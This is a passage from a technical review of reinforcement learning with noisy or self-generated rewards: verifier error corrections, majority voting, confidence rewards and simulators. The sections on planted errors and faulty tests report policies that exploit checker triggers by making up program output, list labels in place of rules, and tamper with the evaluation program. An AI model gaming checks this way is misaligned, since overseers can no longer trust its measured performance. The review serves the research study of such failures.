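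These losses are consistent with the tolerance that Lv and colleagues found. Reversing rewards at random 10% of the time weakens the signal on every question by a fifth, but the rewards still favor correct answers on average. If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, the policy gets accurate rewards on 90% of the questions and consistently misleading ones on the rest.

### Correcting for known error rates

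A developer who knows how often a checker errs can remove the bias that random errors add to the rewards. The backward correction subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. With 10% errors in each direction, an accepted attempt receives 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125. The average reward is then 1 for right attempts and 0 for wrong ones, as it would be with a perfect checker.

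However, the corrected rewards vary much more when J is small. With 40% errors in each direction, the two possible rewards become 3 and −2. The averages are still correct, but this variation means the policy needs more attempts to learn the same thing. GRPO's normalisation would cancel any shift or rescaling of the rewards, so the published methods apply their corrections after that step.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), Cai and colleagues estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small verifier model. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker wrongly rejected certain answer formats. Gains with real verifiers were smaller, at 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to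 6.7 points with learned reward models after estimating the error rates from a labelled sample.

Both corrections share the theory's assumption that the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt is right, and wrong answer keys violate that assumption. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on data with 50% wrong labels and gave it the true error rates, but it didn't consistently improve on plain GRPO. Neither did four other variants of GRPO, and all five methods stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with correct labels. On the uncorrected BIRD examples, the forward correction made one model, GPT-OSS-120B, significantly worse. Rescaling the reward can't help when the key marks a wrong answer as correct every time a question appears, so the developer has to fix the key. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against errors that a policy can learn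 to trigger.

### Planted errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* studies such errors in isolation by adding them to an otherwise exact checker. The task is to add and subtract decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so the researchers knew the policy's true success rate throughout training. They also generated new problems for every step, which ruled out memorised answers. They trained two small models for up to 500 steps and then tested them on 500 new problems.

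| What the checker does wrong | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
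| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format, accuracy mostly lagged behind the clean run and then nearly caught up. The policy learned to avoid the format and then received accurate rewards. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected almost everything, but Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to write text that misled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. If a checker rejected every answer in one subject, the policy would have no such workaround and would learn nothing about that subject.

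False positives tied to a trigger had lasting effects. When the checker accepted near misses, accuracy rose and then reached a plateau well below the clean run. By about step 50, nearly every attempt passed, so the policy had nothing more to learn from. Accuracy also reached a plateau when the trigger was the word "Certainly", but it collapsed when the trigger was "python". In the collapsed run, accuracy fell from about 20% to 0.6%. The 85.6% figure comes from a separate run.

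Rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" had different effects because different behaviour came with each word. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" began its response with the word and then reasoned mostly correctly. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a program, made up its output and gave that as the answer. Early in training, most ordinary attempts failed and every attempt with the rewarded word passed, so GRPO reinforced everything in those attempts, including the invented output.

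The researchers measured this association with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, computed from the oracle's rewards, of the attempts that contain the trigger. A positive value means that attempts with the trigger are right more often than the others. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's attempts, and accuracy collapsed to 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and accuracy reached 89% because the phrase faded from the model's responses as it learned to solve the problems. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, whether they were common or not.

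These results explain why an error rate measured before training predicts so little. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer mistakes on the untrained model's answers, but training ended worse, probably because the reward pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates.

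The damage also depended on how reliably the trigger earned a reward. When writing "python" was rewarded 80% of the time instead of always, training suffered a long delay but did not fully collapse. When it was rewarded half the time, the policy stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as in the clean run, as the theory predicts. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it. However, that model was more vulnerable to near misses, and it collapsed in most settings where the other models had only reached a plateau.

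Access to an oracle helped, but the amount needed depended on the fault. When one training step in ten used the oracle's rewards, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Other runs still collapsed at that rate, and preventing this required the oracle's rewards in every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Once every attempt passed the faulty checker, the steps that used the checker's rewards no longer changed the policy, and all further learning came from the oracle. Preventing collapse on a real task could therefore require trusted verification in half of all training steps.

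The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But it comes from one arithmetic task with triggers the researchers chose, so it shows what can happen but not how often real checkers have faults this easy to find.

### Faults in real tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined naturally occurring test faults. Some wrong programs pass MBPP's own tests, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained one set of policies with the original tests as the reward and another with the extra tests, using the same 250 tasks, seeds and computing budget. The main policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 steps for each reward. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, with a margin of 1.5 points for a meaningful loss.

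Policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than those trained on the extra tests. On 292 held-out tasks scored with the extra tests, they scored 0.20 points lower, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The bound was below the margin here and in two other model families. Any bias in the scoring should favour the policies trained on the extra tests, which makes the small gap more convincing.

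The faults affected the reward. In about 12% of the groups where at least one attempt passed, every passing attempt was a false positive, so GRPO reinforced only attempts that the extra tests rejected. But Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the main model and confirmed real bugs in 47.6%. The extra tests rejected the others for reasons such as faults in those tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

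False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so the policy was not learning to produce more of them. Doubling the runs to 800 steps did not change this. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the passing programs varied widely. For the fault that persisted most, all 55 confirmed bugs were in different programs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing mistakes through and did not teach new ones. Checking 16 attempts per task before training predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong code.

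The experiment had limited power to detect harm because the policies learned little with either reward. They gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on another benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the improvement. Any harm may also have been concentrated in certain tasks. On the 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were leaky, the policies trained on the extra tests did 1.6 points better. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference, and it did not clearly appear in the other model families.

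A shortcut is more dangerous when it works on many tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic-puzzle experiment from Helff and colleagues' *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). The policy had to find a general rule that explained some labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether its answer gave the right labels. Trained models learned to list the labels case by case, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. From about step 250, the training reward kept rising while true performance stalled. A stricter checker, which also required the answer to work on puzzles with the same logical structure, kept reward and true performance close together. The policy may have learned this shortcut because it worked across the whole task family, whereas a bug that passes the tests for one MBPP task is usually no help on the next.

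A model can also learn to cheat during fine-tuning and carry the habit into reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi report that Khalifa and colleagues, in *Countdown-Code* (2026), fine-tuned six models on solutions written by another model, which had cheated in 1.2% of them by interfering with the check. During reinforcement learning on tasks that allowed such interference, two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat on their own, and their true performance levelled off. Removing the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data prevented the cheating that came from fine-tuning.

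Cheating can return after it seems to have stopped. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Wu and Tang gave policies access to the program that evaluated them. Gupta and Joshi describe how early attempts to tamper with the program failed, the attempts stopped for a while, and later ones succeeded. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and truly solved 1.2% of the tasks. A test run that ends before the later attempts would miss the problem.

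### Gains from random rewards

Some policies improve even when the reward has no connection to their answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. J is zero for a random reward, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model was released.

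Lv and colleagues found something similar with a reward that did not depend on the answer but was not random. They collected 40 phrases that often appear in careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", and gave the policy a small reward for each one it used. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, less than six points below the run with correct rewards. Accuracy then declined because the policy kept re-examining its work until it ran out of space to answer. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason before this training, which only brought the ability out.

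Researchers offer three explanations for the gains from random rewards. The first, from Shao and colleagues, is based on GRPO's limit on changes to each token's probability. Random rewards push the policy equally in all directions on average, but the limit cuts off some of these pushes more than others. The remaining pushes favour habits the model already has, and Qwen2.5-Math has a useful habit of working through problems in the style of computer code.

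*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) attributes the gains from incorrect rewards to contaminated benchmarks. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen had probably seen many of the problems before, so training may have helped it recall answers. On a new, uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

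*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) finds the limit too weak to carry a learning signal and instead attributes the improvement to the strength of the starting model. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, models and limits, so their results don't settle which explanation is right, and more than one could be right.

The *Spurious Rewards* experiments also included training with wrong labels, which seemed to work almost as well as training with correct ones. Zhu and Kang showed that many of those labels were actually right, and that training with truly wrong labels did no better than rewarding formatting. This undermines the claim about wrong labels but doesn't resolve the dispute over random rewards, because random rewards, unlike wrong labels, don't favor particular answers.

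The dispute affects how to read the other experiments, because if a policy improves under a noisy checker, part of the gain might have appeared with any reward. To find out how much the checker contributed, researchers need to compare it with random and format-only rewards and test the policy on problems newer than the model.

### Models and tasks tested

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Random noise harmed Llama models more, and they cheated less often, so Qwen results on noise and cheating may not carry over to other model families. The contamination of MATH-500 also casts doubt on results that rely only on Qwen2.5-Math and that benchmark. Zhu and Kang partly avoid this problem by including newer competitions.

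Most of these experiments train a model for a few hundred steps on tasks that need a single short response, such as a sum, a mathematics answer without a proof, or a small Python function. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents on long tasks with a checker of known quality. The closest case is probably Zhu and Kang's work on database queries, where the model could run a query and revise it over several turns. An agent that takes 200 actions has many more chances to encounter a fault in its environment.

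## Experiments that use the model's own judgement as the reward

Answer keys cost money to write, and nobody can write one for an unsolved problem. Self-generated rewards, based on the model's confidence or on agreement among its answers, need no key. If they worked as well as true rewards, a language agent could train on any question it came across. In short training runs they come surprisingly close to working that well, but most longer runs fail.

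### Majority voting

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on questions without reference answers. The model makes 64 attempts at each question, and a program extracts the final answer from each attempt. The most common answer becomes the label. An attempt earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO updates the model on 32 of the attempts. The updated model's attempts then determine new labels, so the labels can improve along with the model.

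With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. The models trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, so these scores show how well a model can adapt to a known set of questions. However, the Qwen model also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. On MATH-500, it learned almost as well as a copy that trained on the same questions with the true answers.

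The best evidence for using voting as the reward is that a trained model can become more accurate than the majority vote it was trained on. On a set of AMC competition problems, single attempts by the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were more than 20 points more accurate than the untrained model's vote. A model that had only learned to repeat its original majority answers would have matched that vote, not exceeded it.

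Some of the improvement was probably superficial. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 45.4 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 16.8 on the hardest. Its average response to the easiest problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, which suggests that the gains came partly from learning to stop and state an answer. The contamination of MATH-500 may also have inflated the Qwen scores.

### Why wrong votes can still help

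When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. This is possible because wrong answers tend to differ from each other. Suppose 3 of 64 attempts are right, 11 share one wrong answer, and the other 50 give various other wrong answers. The shared wrong answer becomes the label, but those 50 attempts still correctly earn 0, so 78% of the rewards are right. When the label is right, all the rewards are right, so the two reported figures imply that about 87% of the rewards were right on questions with wrong labels.

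A high share of correct rewards is weak evidence that the reward is useful. If a model answers correctly 12.9% of the time, a checker that rejected every answer would be correct 87% of the time, but the model would learn nothing from it. In the example, the vote rejects all 3 correct attempts and accepts 11 of the 61 wrong ones, so J is −0.18. Training on that question alone would make the popular wrong answer more common.

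Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the improvement by looking at the whole batch of questions, since every question in a batch changes the same weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own attempts accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of those 76.

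Wrong labels therefore do more harm when their errors push the weights in the same direction. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so going from 1 question to 100 multiplies their combined size by only about 10, while a signal that all the questions share grows by a factor of 100. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each reward's average update and the update from true answers. A cosine of 1 means that the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means that the reward's update points away from the true one.

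| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Cosine with the update from true answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 |
| True rewards, 20% reversed at random | 1.01 |
| True rewards, 20% reversed by a rule about response length | 0.29 |
| True rewards, 31% reversed by the same rule | −0.13 |

The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. The table supports the earlier experiments' distinction between random and systematic errors, and it indicates that the errors from majority voting are the harmless kind, at least at the start of training.

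Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward. When the model made one attempt at each MATH-500 problem, voting improved its score by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for true answers. When the researchers scored the majority answer from 64 attempts instead, voting gave an improvement of only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for true answers. The model trained with voting had mostly learned to give its majority answer more consistently.

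### Confidence and self-written problems

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. This is a problem for many agent tasks, because two correct repairs to the same program can differ in every line. Confidence rewards avoid the comparison. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), replaces the reward in GRPO with self-certainty:

self-certainty = average over all tokens of KL(U ‖ P)

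P is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The KL divergence measures how different the two distributions are. Self-certainty is zero if the model assigns every token equal probability, and it rises as the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

The case for Intuitor is that confident answers are more often right. But a model can also become more confident by changing how it writes. Rewarding confident writing affects every question in a batch, so the errors don't cancel. Wilson and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.90 for Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On two Llama models, the cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79, even after they controlled for response length. In an example from *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), a model's self-certainty rose from 93.7 at its best checkpoint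 to 101.6 at its last, but the final model still got the answer wrong after repeatedly checking its work.

R-Zero applies voting to problems that a model writes itself. The Challenger writes the problems, and the Solver trains on its own majority answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Challenger's reward as highest for problems on which the Solver's confidence is close to 50%, with a penalty for repetition. The Solver learns quickly from problems of this difficulty under GRPO, but the majority vote is less trustworthy on them.

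*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) measured how often voting fails on such problems. Qwen3-4B made eight attempts at each of 29,434 problems. On 9% of them, no answer got at least half the votes. Among problems where the top answer got at most 75% of the votes, this share was 28%. Agreement is rare on long problems because the attempts have many chances to diverge. If two attempts have a 90% chance of matching at each step of a 20-step problem, they have a 12% chance of matching at every step. The paper addresses this by having the model vote on easier problems that isolate parts of the hard one.

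### Longer runs

He et al. argue that all rewards of this kind sharpen the model's original preferences. For voting with a drift penalty of strength β, each round that fully optimises the reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether that answer is right or wrong. If β is 1 and the majority answer starts with 40% of the probability, it has 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three.

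He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Rewards based on voting among the model's own answers at first matched or beat training on true answers, but then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. They also tried five self-generated rewards and tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of attempts. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

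The rewards failed in different ways. With voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 99%, a response of 50 tokens has a probability of 61% and one of 100 tokens only 37%. Rewarding low entropy, meaning low uncertainty about each token, led to repetitive text because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

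The model stayed stable for all 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved its scores on other benchmarks even when nearly all the initial votes on those problems were wrong. One explanation, suggested by He and colleagues, is that a small set changes the model only locally. This may explain why voting worked so well on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and it makes voting more useful for adapting to a particular test than for open-ended training.

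A developer could also stop a longer run before it collapses. But the reward keeps rising throughout, so choosing when to stop requires a set of questions with known answers.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) groups 512 held-out problems by how the untrained model answered them. On 121 problems, the model's most common answer was wrong, but some of its attempts were right. Training with voting raised accuracy on these problems by 25.5 points after 40 steps but by only 18.8 after 100, compared with 49.9 when training used true answers. Between steps 40 and 100 of training with voting, the share of attempts that gave the original wrong answer rose from 22% to 30%. On 82 problems that the untrained model never solved in 32 attempts, accuracy rose after 100 steps by 2.1 points with voting and 18.4 with true answers. Voting can therefore correct some wrong majorities, as Wilson and colleagues found,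 but longer training partly reverses this.

### Which models benefit

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. With 1,024 training problems, voting gave lasting gains only in Qwen models specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

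Llama's failure doesn't necessarily contradict its gains in *TTRL*, because Zuo and colleagues trained it on the test questions, while Rahman and colleagues trained it for longer on a separate set. Wilson and colleagues had also found that, before training began, votes favoured updates that would improve two Llama models, so a good first update evidently doesn't guarantee that longer training will succeed.

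Rahman and colleagues link the difference between models to whether their reasoning supports their answers. On mathematics, Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't justify them, which suggests memorisation. To test this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning, and using voting as the reward then improved the model. Training it on final solutions instead of reasoning did not work. The gains were much larger when they first trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

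This result also shows that a method without labels can depend on labels used earlier. Rahman and colleagues first trained Llama on 43,500 examples of reasoning, keeping only those with correct final answers. The voting stage needed no answer key, but it worked because the model had already learned from these checked solutions.

### Losses behind an improving average

An average score can hide a model's failures on problems it used to solve. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while three models trained on their own votes. Overall, the models got worse on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Most of the improvement in the average came from the models more consistently solving problems they could already solve.

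The losses were concentrated in the weakest model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's reported average still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so either its gains on other problems outweighed the losses or the score comes from an earlier point in the run. The share of worsened problems therefore doesn't measure how much ability the model lost.

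On the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first and almost never by the last third of training. Few of these problems recovered, because once a wrong answer has a firm majority, every vote strengthens it. Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no answer key. The majority answers change often while the right answer can still win, then stop changing shortly before accuracy falls.

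TTRL-Guard uses this sign to adjust training. It reduces the reward while the majority is unstable, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips many updates on problems where a contested vote has settled. It scored 2.1 to 5.1 points higher than plain voting on average over four benchmarks, and the share of problems that got worse for Llama fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. TTRL-Guard uses no outside labels, but without a comparison with true answers, we don't know how much of the remaining gap it closes.

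*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when a strong majority votes for it, and otherwise uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers.

### Getting the votes from elsewhere

In plain voting, each update changes the model that produces the next labels. Two groups have tried to weaken this feedback loop by taking the votes from a different source.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two sources of reward. In one version, the model answers each question in its original wording and in a rephrased form, and the answer that wins the vote on one wording becomes the label for the other. This version relies on a larger outside model, Qwen3-32B, to rephrase the questions. Training was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 problems.

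In the other version, a slowly changing copy of the model acts as the teacher. Early in training, each update moves the teacher's weights 1% of the way towards the current model, and later updates move them even less. If the model suddenly develops a bad habit, it therefore takes time to affect the labels. Training stayed stable on both datasets, and this version needs nothing from outside except the questions and a program that compares answers. Freezing the teacher lowered accuracy. After training on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 78.0% on MATH-500 with a frozen teacher and 80.6% with a slowly changing one.

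*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together, using each model's votes as the other's labels. Its theory considers one question at a time and treats all wrong answers as the same. Under these assumptions, a model that trains on its own votes converges on the right answer if it starts out right more than half the time, and on the wrong one if it starts below half. Two models that label for each other both converge on the right answer if their starting accuracies add up to more than 100%, so a model that is right 20% of the time can learn from one that is right 90% of the time.

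The same rule means a weak partner can do harm. A model that is right 60% of the time would improve alone, but if paired with one that is right 30% of the time, both would converge on the wrong answer. The method therefore works best when the models make different mistakes. At the end of training, the majority answers of two models from the same family agreed on 79.8% of problems, compared with 68.4% for models from different families. Rephrasing one model's questions lowered agreement to 60.4%. Across 12 runs, gains over plain voting tended to be larger when the models agreed less.

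Here too, training works better when both models keep learning. When Qwen2.5-3B only supplied labels for Qwen2.5-7B, the larger model averaged 55.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when it learned from its own votes. It reached 57.4% when the two models trained each other, and 58.2% when its partner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead.

The next table gives MATH-500 scores from both projects. The first three models trained on DAPO-14k with a slowly changing teacher. The last two trained with each other on MATH problems, and one of them was given rephrased questions.

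| Model | Before training (%) | Own votes (%) | Votes from the other source (%) | True answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.4 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.2 | 73.4 | 77.8 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.2 | 42.8 | 49.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6 | 74.4 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.0 | 55.6 | 53.2 |

With the slowly changing teacher, the two Qwen3 models improved 53% to 58% as much as they did with true answers, and Llama-3.2-3B improved just as much with either. With mutual labelling, Qwen2.5-7B improved 98% as much as with true answers, and Llama-3.1-8B did better than it did with true answers.

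True answers have a clearer advantage when the training problems are harder. When Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO-14k instead of MATH, its MATH-500 score rose from 82.6% to 86.6% with true answers but barely changed with the slowly changing teacher, going from 80.8% to 80.6%. On AIME 2024, after training on DAPO-14k, the model improved 60% as much with the teacher as with true answers. Yang and colleagues trained their language models only on MATH, so their results don't show whether mutual labelling would match true answers on harder problems.

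Their claim to beat true answers on average also needs qualifying. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.3% with mutual labelling and rephrased questions, compared with 57.9% with true answers. But its higher average came from a 7.1-point lead on one science benchmark, and it scored lower than with true answers on all three mathematics benchmarks. The other three models matched or beat their scores with true answers on most of the mathematics benchmarks.

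Mutual labelling also depends on more outside resources than the slowly changing teacher does. It needs a second, separately trained model, and the version in the table uses DeepSeek-R1 to rephrase the questions. Training two models takes about twice as much compute, but training each on its own votes with the same total compute gave worse results.

### Small amounts of outside checking

When a task is easy to check, the model's own judgement may be a good enough reward for longer training. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution and judged whether it was correct, and this judgement was the reward. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own mistakes as a judge, but then recovered while true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B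 improved from just above 60% to more than 80%. The base version learned with only one of the two judging prompts tested. These results fit the generation-verification gap, the idea that checking a solution can be easier than finding one.

For harder tasks, a developer can add a program that checks some of the model's work. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the vote but uses a tool to check attempts and gives the verified ones more weight. Suppose 20 attempts share a wrong answer and 12 give the right one. If the tool confirms 6 of the right attempts and 1 of the wrong ones, and each confirmed attempt counts as five votes, the right answer wins by 36 to 24. The tool can make some mistakes and still correct the label, but it must confirm right attempts more often than wrong ones. It can't help if none of the attempts reaches the right answer.

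*JURY-RL* (2026) uses a stricter check. The model attempts each question several times, and a formal proof determines whether the majority answer earns the reward. One language model produces up to eight translations of the question and answer into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A second model selects a translation that matches the original, and a third makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. Each of these three models has 32 billion parameters. Checking only the majority answer reduces the computation needed, because one proof can settle the reward for every attempt at a question.

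Lean checks proofs reliably, but the reward also depends on the translation into Lean. If the Lean statement differs from the original question, a valid proof can reward a wrong answer. The prover can also fail to prove a correct answer, especially when the problem is hard. JURY-RL therefore replaces the policy's judgement with an exact check plus three outside models, but the policy could still learn to exploit the translator's mistakes.

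## Experiments with learned judges, simulators or no reward

When an agent submits a form on a website, the confirmation page shows that the site accepted it, but not that every entry was right. A program can't easily score tasks like this. Majority voting rarely helps, because good attempts can differ too much to compare. Researchers have therefore trained agents without any reward, inside simulated environments, or with a language model as the judge.

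### Learning from consequences

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the visible results of an agent's unscored actions as training data. The method starts with expert demonstrations of each task. At each step, the untrained agent proposes several actions that differ from the expert's. The researchers carry out each one and record the result, such as an error message or a new page.

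The paper compares two ways of using these records. In implicit world modelling, the agent first learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action, such as the error message that follows an invalid date. It then learns to imitate the expert. In self-reflection, the model sees where the expert's action and an alternative each led, and explains in writing why the expert's was better. If the task is to buy a shirt for under $20, the explanation might be that the red shirt costs $30 and the blue one $15. The agent then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action.

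The researchers tested both methods on three Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in eight environments that included household tasks, science experiments, travel planning, tool use and web navigation. Both methods beat plain imitation of the expert in all 24 combinations of model and environment, by an average of 5.0 points for world modelling and 6.5 for self-reflection. Self-reflection helped most with travel planning, where Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 17.2% to 32.2%. On WebArena-Lite, a set of realistic web tasks, no model scored above 8.5%.

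The gains depended on seeing real consequences. With plain imitation, Llama-3.1-8B had a success rate of 47.3% in WebShop, an online shop. The rate fell to 25.0% when the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, much as in STaR. It rose to 58.2% with self-reflection, which uses the observed results.

These methods use no reward, but the expert's action plays much the same role as a correct answer. Self-reflection assumes that the expert's action is better than every alternative, which is sometimes false. Zhang and colleagues found that comparing more alternatives eventually stopped helping, partly because some of them would also have led to success. The demonstrations also account for most of the improvement. In WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B went from 0% to 47.3% through imitation alone, and early experience added about 11 points. Early experience did reduce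 the number of demonstrations needed. Both methods beat imitation of the full set with an eighth of the demonstrations in WebShop and with half in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks.

Zhang and colleagues measured all these gains with the benchmarks' own scoring, so a developer without such a benchmark could use the methods but could not easily tell whether they had worked. In three environments with rewards, the researchers followed early experience with GRPO, and the agents outperformed those starting GRPO from imitation alone. The lead grew in ALFWorld and shrank in some other cases, but never reversed. GRPO was unstable and gave the worst results when applied directly to the untrained models. Early experience therefore made later training with rewards more effective, but did not replace it.

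### Training inside a simulator

A model that can predict the results of actions could also replace the environment. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a simulator, DreamGym, made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on recorded trajectories from real environments. The simulator takes the task, the agent's actions so far and some similar past trajectories, then generates reasoning about the latest action and a text description of the next state. The same model also judges whether the agent has completed the task and, if so, gives a reward of 1.

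The table shows average success rates for three agents trained with GRPO. A transition is one action and its result.

| Where the agents trained | Real transitions used by GRPO | WebShop (%) | ALFWorld (%) | WebArena-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| Simulator | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| Simulator, then real environment | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

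Training in the simulator nearly matched real training in WebShop but fell 5.5 points short in ALFWorld. After a short period of additional real training, the simulator-trained agents beat those that had used 16 times as many real transitions. The simulator's lead on WebArena-Lite is weaker evidence, because that environment can't be reliably reset between attempts, so reinforcement learning in it barely works. The paper's text also gives success rates above 30% on WebArena-Lite, but its results table lists 9.1% to 14.5%.

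The zero in the table doesn't count the real trajectories that the simulator learned from. Chen and colleagues found that with only 10,000 recorded transitions from WebShop, the simulator could train an agent to a success rate above 50%.

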